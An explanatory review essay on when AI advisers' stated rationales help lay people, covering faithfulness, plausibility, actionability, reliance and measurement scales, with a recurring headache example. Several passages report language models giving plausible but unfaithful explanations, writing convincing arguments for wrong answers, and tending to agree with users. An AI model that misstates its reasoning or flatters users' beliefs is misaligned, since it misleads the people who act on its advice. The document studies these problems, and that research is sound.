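# When AI Explanations Fail to Help: Rationale Quality, Comprehension and Usable Advice

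## AI advice and the reasons given with it

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends an answer or a course of action to a person, who makes the final decision. Chatbots advise people on symptoms, contracts and tax forms, while specialised systems advise professionals, such as bank staff who look for fraud. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text, and they readily add reasons to their answers. An AI system's rationale is the set of reasons it gives in ordinary language for its answer or advice. A rationale can help a person without expertise to understand the advice, judge whether it is right and act on it. It can also make the advice more convincing without helping the person in any of these ways.

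Suppose a woman suddenly gets an extremely bad headache one evening and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot recommends that she see a doctor and explains fluently that headaches have many causes, that stress and dehydration are common ones, that a few causes involve the blood vessels of the brain, and that only an examination can tell them apart. Everything in the explanation is true, but it gives no deadline, so she does not know whether to leave now or ring her doctor in the morning. It also mentions no further symptom that would change the advice.

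*Headaches*, a page for patients from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), sorts headaches by urgency but gives hardly any reasons for its advice. It tells people to call 999 or go to A&E, the hospital emergency department, if a headache started suddenly and is extremely painful, comes with trouble speaking or walking, or follows a head injury in the past three months. It also tells them not to drive themselves to A&E and to bring any medicines they take. For a headache with vomiting, it advises an urgent appointment or help from the 111 advice line, and for regular headaches, an ordinary appointment. A sudden, extremely painful headache could come from a bleed around the brain (a subarachnoid haemorrhage). *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) included this condition among the scenarios in a trial of chatbots.

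### Five questions about one reply

One can ask whether the chatbot's advice is right, whether its rationale is plausible, whether the rationale is faithful, whether the woman understands it and whether she can act on it. A small change to the reply can change the answer to one of these questions without changing the answers to the others.

The advice in the original reply is correct but too vague to be safe. Suppose the chatbot had instead recommended lying down in a dark room because intense headaches are often migraines. That advice would be dangerous, but its rationale would have high plausibility, which is how convincing or sensible a rationale seems to a reader. If the chatbot had recommended calling 999 because headaches are contagious, she should make the call but doubt the reason.

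Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale describes what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish it from plausibility, since either can occur without the other. The chatbot might recommend an ambulance and cite the sudden onset, when it would have recommended one to anyone who typed the word "extremely". The advice is right and the reason is medically sound, but the reason did not produce the answer. Or the chatbot might settle on migraine because she mentioned that bright lights hurt, and cite that as its reason. The rationale would then accurately describe a mistake, a possibility that Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*.

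She cannot detect any of this by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation, so people who rate explanations are rating plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model, such as deleting the words about the sudden onset, sending the message again and checking whether the advice changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such tests are harder to interpret with language models, because a model may change its answer when someone removes a comma, or answer from what it learned in training rather than from the message. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure faithfulness in degrees, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so departs from it somewhere. They warn that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant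 will reoffend, together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may mistake the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Comprehension is what a reader can correctly state or infer after reading a rationale, as shown by a test rather than by her own report that she understood. Suppose the chatbot writes that acute cephalalgia of maximal intensity warrants emergent neuroimaging to exclude aneurysmal rupture. The advice is right and a doctor would find the rationale sensible, but the woman may have no idea what it means. The original reply is in plain words, and she can follow every sentence. But if a simple test asked her whether the advice would be the same had the pain built up over two days, nothing in the reply would let her work out the answer.

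The last property is actionability, or how far an explanation lets a person choose and carry out a suitable next step. Health educators have treated it as separate from understanding for some time. *What Is the PEMAT?*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the agency's tool for scoring patient leaflets. The agency defines a leaflet as understandable when people of diverse backgrounds and varying health literacy can process and explain its key messages. It is actionable when the same people can identify what they can do. The tool scores the two separately.

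The original headache reply would be easy to understand but hard to act on. "Call 999 now" is easy to act on but doesn't tell her why she should. An instruction to get a brain scan within the hour is clear, but she can't order one herself. "Take two painkillers and go to bed" is harmful here because it is so easy to follow. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, though Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose unfaithful explanations still improve its users' decisions.

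### Where the reasons come from

The paragraph under the chatbot's advice could have come about in several ways, and its appearance gives little away.

Many current models write a long passage of text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before their final answer. In it the model may restate the question, try an approach, check an intermediate result and drop an approach that fails. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on what came before, so the trace can shape the answer. Traces range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models. For the headache, a trace might cover migraine, tension and bleeding before the model answers.

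Because the trace comes before the answer, people tend to read it as a record of where the answer came from. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call this reading a "provenance explanation" and caution against it. They note that a trace can help a model reach the right answer without faithfully representing the model's internal computation, or even making sense to a human reader.

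Most people never see a trace. The large commercial services provide a summary instead. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, says that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original trace. On recent Claude models, even the summary is hidden unless the developer requests it. OpenAI's summaries are also optional, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, can read the full trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host its open-weight gpt-oss models to return the trace by default, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer this.

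A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out something that mattered, and the reader has no original to compare it with. It may also include ideas that didn't affect the answer. In one sample in OpenAI's guide, someone asks for the capital of France. The summary includes the idea that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is a single sentence that only names Paris.

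A post-hoc explanation is one that a system produces after its answer, to justify or describe it. The woman gets one if she asks the chatbot why she should see a doctor. The model receives the conversation so far, including its own advice, and continues with text that fits. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that it has no access to the internal process behind its earlier output and generates the explanation as it generates any other text. A different model can also write the explanation. Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 answer exam problems and then had DeepSeek V3 write an argument that each answer was correct. Half of the answers that participants saw were wrong, and those came with arguments too. In an older design, which Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, developers train a separate text generator on examples of explanations. The generator learns what explanations sound like, so its explanations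 tend to be plausible but are not necessarily faithful.

The reasons a model gives can influence its advice only if it writes them before the advice. Reasons written afterwards may still repeat considerations from a hidden reasoning trace, which can also influence the advice.

Some explanations begin as numbers, such as the scores that feature attribution gives each part of the input, or feature, for how much it contributed to the output. Features may be columns in a data table or words, as in *CafGa* (2025), a tool for explaining language models. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average output, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. It then averages each feature's changes over every order in which the features could be added.

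Suppose a model for sorting patients puts the chance of an emergency at 10% for the average patient. The estimate rises to 50% if the only input is that the headache began suddenly, to 20% if the only input is that the pain is extreme, and to 80% with both inputs. Sudden onset adds 40 points if it is entered first and 60 if it is entered second, so its score is the average, 50 points. Extreme pain adds 10 or 30 points, so its score is 20. The two scores add up to the 70-point difference between 10% and 80%.

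Few patients would want to read a table of feature scores, so developers now pass it to a language model and ask for prose. The prompt in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) contains a description of SHAP and of the dataset, the model's predicted probability, rules for the narrative, and a table with each feature's score, its value in this case and its average value. In one row of the sample table, "Goals" has a score of 0.135 and a value of 2, compared with an average of 1.5. The language model writes a draft and revises it in response to feedback on faithfulness and coherence. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), on energy systems, describes a prompt that also includes scores for how reliable the explanation is.

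*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a banking system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. In its example, the raw attribution is a variable named `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum` with a SHAP score of +0.34. The system's language model turns this into "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline", which is much easier to read but omits the size of the contribution. Herrewijnen and colleagues caution that such narratives can omit parts of the original attribution, read too much into it or invent causes. In the headache example, the score of 50 for sudden onset means that this feature raised the model's estimate, but a poorly written narrative could state that the sudden onset caused the emergency.

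### What a non-expert can check

A doctor who read the advice about the dark room would quickly notice the problem, because she knows what else a sudden, extreme headache can mean and would weigh the rationale against that knowledge. The woman at home has little more than the rationale to go on. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the example of medical diagnosis to show that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader of an explanation in which a doctor recognises flawed reasoning or invented content. Plausibility therefore depends on the reader, and a high rating from lay readers is little evidence of how an expert would rate the same text.

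Palod and colleagues observe that people who can verify an answer, from their own knowledge or with outside tools, do not depend on the explanation and may ignore it. People who cannot verify the answer have to rely on the explanation for evidence, but those with no background at all find every explanation equally opaque. To find readers between these extremes, Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to engage with an explanation but usually too little to solve the problem.

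Expertise in this sense depends on the question as well as the person. The doctor is a non-expert when she asks a chatbot about her pension. A non-expert also has some information that the AI adviser lacks. If the chatbot writes in its rationale that the headache came on gradually, the woman can see at once, without medical training, that it misread her message. She could also check the NHS page, if she thinks to doubt a confident answer while she is in pain.

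### Following the advice

Reliance is how often a person follows the AI's advice. It describes behaviour, so someone can report little trust in chatbots and still rely on them heavily. Overreliance is following the advice when it is wrong.

Whether high reliance is good depends on which advice people follow. Suppose an adviser answers ten questions and gets six right. A user who accepts all six right answers and three of the four wrong ones has a reliance rate of 90%, including three cases of overreliance. A user who accepts only the six right answers has a reliance rate of 60% and no overreliance. A rationale that makes every answer more convincing tends to raise reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

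The woman is over-relying on the chatbot if she lies down in the dark room because the explanation about migraine sounded sensible. She makes the opposite mistake if the chatbot tells her to call 999 and she stays at home because the remark about contagion was absurd. In that case, a bad rationale has led her to reject good advice.

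## Theory: when a stated reason can improve a decision

Suppose the woman with the headache has only two options, going to A&E tonight or waiting until morning, and the chatbot recommends one of them. She ends up with the right option if she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Over many such decisions,

accuracy = p × (acceptance when right) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance when wrong)

where p is the AI's own accuracy and the two acceptance rates are the shares of right and wrong advice that a person follows. A rationale for a finished answer cannot change p. It improves a person's judgement of the advice only if it affects her acceptance of right and wrong answers differently.

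A reader might accept 70% of all advice, right or wrong. Rationale A makes every answer more convincing, so she accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers. With rationale B, she accepts 90% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, her accuracy with rationale B is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%.

| Reader's accuracy | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
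|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale (accepts 70% of all advice) | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Rationale A (accepts 90% of all advice) | 50% | 74% | 86% |
| Rationale B (accepts 90% of right and 40% of wrong advice) | 75% | 84% | 88.5% |
| Always follows the AI | 50% | 80% | 95% |

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, rationale A adds 12 points, but only because it brings the reader closer to accepting all the advice. She would reach 80% by accepting all of it without reading any rationale. If she accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate a, the formula simplifies to (1 − p) + a(2p − 1). Accepting more advice then raises her accuracy if the AI is right more than half the time, makes no difference at exactly half, and lowers her accuracy below that.

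Rationale B raises her accuracy above 80% because, in every 100 decisions, she catches 12 of the AI's 20 errors and rejects only 8 of its 80 right answers. At the same rates, with an AI that is right 95% of the time, she would catch 3 errors but reject 9 or 10 right answers. Once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time, she would do better to accept all its advice, even though she can still partly tell right advice from wrong.

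The share of AI advice that people accept is a poor guide to the accuracy of their decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who accept two thirds of its advice. Depending on which advice they accept, they could be right every time or only a third of the time.

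Accuracy can also be misleading. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a rationale that left acceptance of right answers at 70% and cut acceptance of wrong ones to 10% would give the reader 74% accuracy. This matches her accuracy with rationale A, but she would accept 58% of all advice, compared with 90% under rationale A. Schoeffer and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, warn that two interventions can raise accuracy equally while one increases reliance and the other reduces it.

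### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying how people tell signals from noise, separates a person's ability to recognise right advice from her general willingness to take it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI advisers. It converts the rates at which a person accepts right and wrong advice into z-scores, which are positions on a standard normal curve. Her discrimination, d′, is the z-score for right advice minus the z-score for wrong advice. Her response bias, c, is the average of the two z-scores with its sign reversed, and it is negative if she tends to accept advice regardless of its quality.

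The reader in the example starts with a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.52. Rationale A leaves d′ at 0 and moves c to −1.28. Rationale B raises d′ to 1.53 and leaves c almost unchanged at −0.51.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. People who initially disagreed with it switched to its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. They were somewhat able to recognise good advice, but mostly they were reluctant to take any. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 conditions, and these showed no clear overall pattern in how well people told good advice from bad or how willing they were to take it.

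One of the four came from an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. With a gap that large, people gain by accepting more of the AI's advice, whatever their reason. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) calculated that heatmaps of the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points over the AI's answer alone, and that heatmaps that coloured words at random raised it by 7. Random colouring cannot show anyone which reviews are fake, so this looks like a real case of rationale A.

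A change in bias can also go unnoticed when accuracy stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that overall accuracy was similar across designs of AI support, but that people who received a recommendation demanded less evidence before they decided.

With more than two options, someone who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer. The last part of the formula then becomes (1 − p) × error recovery, where error recovery is the share of wrong AI answers that a person rejects and replaces with the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery, who gets 80% right alone, reaches 82% with the AI, and Blake goes from 50% to 55%. Both judge the advice perfectly,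 and their results differ mostly because Avery is more accurate alone.

### Reasons that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. If an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, she would have to solve the maze herself. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems, whose solutions seem hard to find but are quick to check.

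The check has limits even in a maze. A path that crosses a wall is invalid, but the maze may still have a valid one. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is little help, and Fok and Weld expect people would need to see the shortest path to each.

The same form of explanation can let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia shows whether the AI's answer is right. But an AI asked whether a film review is positive can highlight the praise for the special effects and answer yes, even though the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible. Those highlights show what influenced the AI, but not whether it was right. The AI will give credible reasons for many of its errors and bad reasons for some of its right answers.

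For the woman with the headache, a list of possible causes is like the highlighted praise. A rationale that cites the NHS instruction to call 999 for a sudden, extremely painful headache is more like the encyclopaedia sentence, because she can look up the page and compare it with her symptoms. She doesn't need medical training to do this, but she does need to know that the NHS is a reliable source. Fok and Weld note that every check depends on some knowledge of what a correct answer looks like.

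Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In the other 24, the explanation did not allow a check. Only three of those showed complementary performance, and those three also showed it when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed a check, so this is weaker support than a successful prediction would be.

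Guo and colleagues reject the argument in its strict form. A notice that an AI is often wrong does not verify any particular answer, but it may lead people to rely on something they know and the AI does not. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that also seems to count against the argument. Example-based explanations helped people and the AI together outperform either alone, while feature-based explanations increased overreliance. Examples rarely prove an answer, but they can reveal that a case is beyond the AI's abilities.

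Fok and Weld could reply that verification is a matter of degree, and that noticing a glaring flaw in an explanation is a partial check on the answer. This is reasonable but risks being circular, since almost any explanation that helped could then count as a partial check. Researchers can avoid this if, before testing whether an explanation helps, they rate how far it lets people check the answer. The weaker claim that explanations help mainly when they make answers easier to check fits most of the evidence.

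### Whether people bother to check

A rationale that makes an answer checkable helps only if the reader checks it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats checking as a choice people make by weighing effort against reward, often unconsciously. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer. The paper therefore predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and that people will check more when more is at stake.

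Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance.
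- Written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) were no better than no explanation, even in the largest mazes.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People followed wrong answers less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

The bonus could matter because it changes how much a check is worth. If one answer in five is wrong, a check that always led to the right exit would be worth 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. By the same reasoning, it can be sensible not to check. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, that counts as overreliance, but her strategy was sound. They propose judging reliance by whether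 a person relies on whichever is more likely to be right, herself or the AI, given what she knows at the time.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think*, describe people as less calculating. They hold that people rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form general habits about when to follow the AI. If so, making advice easier to check would not change the behaviour of someone who habitually accepts it. The two accounts may be compatible, because people could learn their habits from experience of effort and reward. The maze participants had a good opportunity to learn such habits, because they practised with the AI and found out after each practice maze whether they had been right, but a patient who asks a chatbot one question gets no such practice.

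Even when an explanation saves effort, people may not use that effort for checking. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and in a simulated radiology task. People worked faster with the explanations, but they were no less likely to follow the system's errors and sometimes more likely. Vasconcelos and colleagues could answer that these explanations did not make errors easy enough to see, but almost any negative result could be explained that way. They gave a similar explanation for their own medium-difficulty mazes, where they had predicted a benefit and found none.

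The maze results show that explanations can reduce overreliance under favourable conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had low stakes, one clearly right answer and explanations without flaws. When a chatbot makes a medical error, its explanation usually doesn't reveal the mistake as clearly as a line drawn through a maze wall.

### The most an explanation could add

Accuracy weights all errors equally, but waiting until morning with a bleed around the brain is much worse than going to A&E for a migraine. Guo and colleagues therefore score each decision by its consequences, and value an explanation by how much it improves the expected score.

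Guo and colleagues' main example is a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and no biopsy scores 0.5 either way. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. With no other information, the best policy is to take no biopsies, for an average of 0.5. Now suppose a scan divides the patients into two equal groups, and 70% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease. The best policy is now to take biopsies only in the high-risk group, which raises the average to 0.6, so the scan is worth 0.1. Guo and colleagues used real hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate that the available information about patients was worth about 0.12.

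This calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how each piece of information relates to the disease. Guo and colleagues prove that if she already has the details of the case and the AI's answer, an explanation that depends only on those is worth nothing to her, because she could have worked out everything it contains. If such explanations help real people, it is because people do not get everything they could out of the information they already have.

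Guo and colleagues suggest three measurements. Researchers should first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from the details of the case, because if that gain is small, no explanation of those details can help much. Next, they should observe the decisions people make without explanations and calculate how much of the gain those people miss. Finally, they should give people the explanation and measure how their decisions change.

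Heatmaps improved people's performance in the task with fake hotel reviews, where there was plenty of room for improvement because people without explanations missed most of the possible gain. In a task where people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations contained little that people had not already considered, and their effects ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one.

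*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), by Guo and other colleagues, uses similar calculations to separate two kinds of loss. It compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but chooses the best occasions to do so. The ideal decision-maker's losses come from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the person's additional losses come from choosing the wrong occasions.

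The ideal decision-maker is an odd standard for a person without expertise, because the ideal decision-maker already knows how often a sudden headache means a bleed. The woman at home may need the chatbot to tell her exactly that. The proof therefore does not show that rationales are useless to lay people, who may have the most to gain from them. It also does not cover a chatbot that searches the web and adds facts that were not in the woman's message.

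The method also has practical difficulties. Someone has to decide how much worse a missed bleed is than an unnecessary trip to hospital, although Guo and colleagues offer a worst-case calculation for when nobody can settle on a scoring. Researchers must also sort free texts into groups of similar ones, because no two are quite alike, and the estimate depends on how they group them.

### Why an empty reason can persuade

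Under all of these accounts, people should generally ignore a rationale that contains no useful information, but psychologists have found several reasons why they may not.

Processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in, can affect whether they believe it. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. Well-organised prose may have a similar effect, and language models produce it for both right and wrong answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that these models tend to agree with their users, so their explanations often fit what the reader already believes.

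People also overestimate how well they understand how things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how each one worked. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was much weaker for film plots and for procedures such as recipes. They studied what people believed they already knew, not what they had learned from a text. Still, someone who has just read a chatbot's account of the blood vessels in the brain could easily make the same mistake, and would discover it only by trying to explain the account to somebody else.

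In the best-known study of empty reasons, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter ask people about to use a copying machine at a New York university whether she could go first. When she had five pages and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When she added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, about as many as when she said she was in a rush (94%).

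In the second half of the experiment, the experimenter had 20 pages to copy and the empty reason had no effect. With either the empty reason or no reason, 24% of people agreed, compared with 42% for the real reason. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any reason will do, though people often cite the five-page result as proof of that. People apparently paid more attention to the reason when the favour was bigger, which fits the cost-benefit account. The groups were small, with about 15 people in each of the five-page conditions. In a partial replication, Valerie Folkes (1985) found that people responded to the content of reasons and were less willing to agree when the requester simply did not want to wait.

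People can also let a stranger go first without believing her. The copying-machine study therefore shows that an empty reason can change behaviour when little is at stake, but not that it makes advice seem true. Researchers have since tested AI advice with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful information.

### Judging explanations by what people can do

If convincing reasons can be empty, researchers need another standard for a good explanation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability, the field that tries to explain how AI models work, should judge its results by actionability, meaning how far a finding leads to concrete decisions that people would not have made otherwise. The paper uses the word more broadly than health educators do, since it also covers a developer who repairs a model. End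 users typically act by trusting an answer, overriding it or changing how they use the system.

An explanation can change decisions for the worse, and even rationale A leads people to act in ways they otherwise would not have. To address this, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to specify the action (concreteness) and then show that it brings a benefit (validation). For end users, validation usually means an experiment on whether they perform better. They also call for separate tests of whether users understand an explanation, because an accurate account of a model can be unusable.

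David Bau, a researcher in the same field, has defended curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody can predict which findings will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that not every study needs an immediate use. They disagree with Bau mostly about what the field should reward. That disagreement matters little for a rationale given with advice, which is meant to be used immediately.

Herrewijnen and colleagues apply the standard of actionability to self-explanations, the reasons that language models give for their own answers. They describe these as "highly plausible, questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable". They warn against acting on unfaithful explanations because they think actionability complements faithfulness but cannot replace it. They also doubt the existing tests of faithfulness. If they are right, users can act on self-explanations but have no reliable way to tell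 which ones are faithful and therefore safe to act on.

The claims do not strictly contradict each other, because "questionably faithful" does not mean unfaithful, and an explanation can make action possible without making it safe. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend that decision-makers treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its answer. If the value of an explanation lies in the argument, it should not matter whether the argument describes the model's reasoning. Fok and Weld explicitly argue that, for a single decision, an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it lets the person check the answer. If the chatbot that reacts only to the word "extremely" cites the NHS instruction about sudden headaches, the woman can look it up, see that it fits and safely call 999.

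Faithfulness matters when the next step depends on how the model works. If a bank's system rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but gives her income as the reason, she may spend a year raising her income for nothing. Faithfulness also matters to an auditor looking for discrimination, or to a user deciding whether to trust the system next time. Herrewijnen and colleagues advise treating explanations as arguments, and their warning conflicts with that advice if it applies to every explanation, but not if it applies only to uses like these.

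A reader who treats a rationale as an argument but cannot check it fully still has to decide how much weight to give it. Few medical arguments are conclusive, and the weight of an inconclusive one depends on how easily the model could have produced an equally good argument for a wrong answer. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives a convincing argument for 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing argument then leaves the chance that the answer is right at 80%. If the AI could produce one for only 40% of its wrong answers, but still did so for 90% of its right ones, a convincing argument would raise that chance to 90%.

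## Measuring whether a rationale is understood and useful

Researchers who want to know whether a rationale helps people have to decide whom to test and on what task. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation tests the intended users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
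- Human-grounded evaluation tests people, often lay volunteers, on a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formula, for example by how few features they mention.

For the headache advice, an application-grounded study would follow people with real symptoms and record where they went for care. A human-grounded study might give volunteers a written case and ask what the patient should do. A functionally grounded study might count the long words in the chatbot's reply.

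The less realistic levels of evaluation are useful only if their results predict those at the more realistic levels, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list this as an open problem. They recommend functionally grounded evaluation mainly for kinds of explanation that have already done well in tests with people. They also want application-grounded studies to include human-written explanations for comparison.

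### Ratings by readers

The quickest way to find out whether people understood a rationale is to ask them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) offer the Explanation Satisfaction Scale for this, and define satisfaction as how far users feel they understand the system. People rate their agreement with several statements, usually from 1 to 5. A version for apps, in the appendix of *Features of Explainability* (2022), begins "From the explanation, I understand how the app works."

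Hoffman and colleagues found that people who agreed with one statement on the scale tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, was 0.86). They then had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged about 43 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describing the scale as widely used but never psychometrically validated.

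Baer and colleagues make the stronger argument. Consistent answers show that the statements measure the same thing, which may not be understanding. The bad explanations in the test were also sparse and full of irrelevant details, so the result does not show that people would give a fluent but wrong explanation a low rating.

The System Causability Scale, from *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020), has ten statements, such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations." The score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by 50. A doctor who used it to rate a heart-disease risk calculator gave six fives, one four and three threes, for a score of 43/50, or 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.2, and answering "neutral" throughout gives 0.6, so scores look more favourable than they are. Holzinger and colleagues also caution that the step from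 "disagree" to "neutral" may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree", which makes it doubtful that the ratings should be added.

The scale suits experts better than lay people. One of its statements is that the data included all relevant known causal factors, which the woman with the headache could not judge.

Trust scales work in the same way. The one in *Features of Explainability*, taken from Hoffman and colleagues, includes "I am wary of the app", where agreement lowers the score. Agreeing that one can count on the app to be correct all the time raises the score, although this would be a mistake about any AI adviser that sometimes errs. Hoffman and colleagues want users to know when to trust a system and when not to, but a single total cannot show this. They recommend asking about trust repeatedly during an experiment, since one strange error can destroy it.

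### Tests with right answers

A comprehension test has questions with right answers, either about the subject of the advice or about the AI. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested understanding of the subject. They had 189 Americans practise choosing the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice case everyone saw the best age, and two of the three groups also read an explanation. Everyone then did ten new cases without help. The score was the average gap in years between the chosen age and the best one.

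One group read explanations with usable content, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another group read placebic explanations, for example that filing at 70 would bring this individual the most benefits in the long run. The average error was 2.5 years with usable explanations, 3.1 with placebic ones and 2.9 with no explanation. People given usable explanations did clearly better than those given placebic ones. They also earned larger accuracy bonuses than people given no explanation, but their average error was not reliably lower.

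Nobody had an explanation during the final test, so the score reflects what people had learned. It cannot show whether they could spot bad advice, because every practice explanation came with a right answer.

Researchers can also test people before and after they read a rationale. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had five people answer each quiz question, read a rationale by an older language model such as GPT-3, and answer again. They counted a rationale as useful if the majority answer went from wrong to right, as not useful if the final majority answer was wrong, and as "unsure" if the majority answer was right both times. For one set of yes/no questions, 18% of the rationales were useful, 35% were not useful and 47% were unsure.

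These categories are crude, since "not useful" covers both rationales that misled people who had been right and rationales that left a wrong answer unchanged. A rationale can also count as useful when it is false. For example, one question was whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a Black American cultural movement of the 1920s. The rationale placed the start of the movement in the late 1600s, and people who believed it correctly answered yes.

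New questions give a better idea of what people have understood. In one example from Joshi and colleagues, the original question is whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and the rationale gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. The new question is whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Someone who learned only that the first answer was yes will get this wrong, but someone who took in the two areas will get it right. Joshi and colleagues also used rephrased questions and questions that needed similar reasoning. They found that useful rationales helped people answer the new questions, while other rationales could mislead them.

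*Conversational Explanations* (2025) tests people on the AI itself by asking them to pick which of three image-recognition models will be most accurate on new images. All three models label the same five images identically, and only their explanations differ. However, the researchers selected images for which the more accurate models had more reasonable explanations. A person could therefore do well by picking the model whose explanations looked most sensible, so the test comes close to measuring plausibility.

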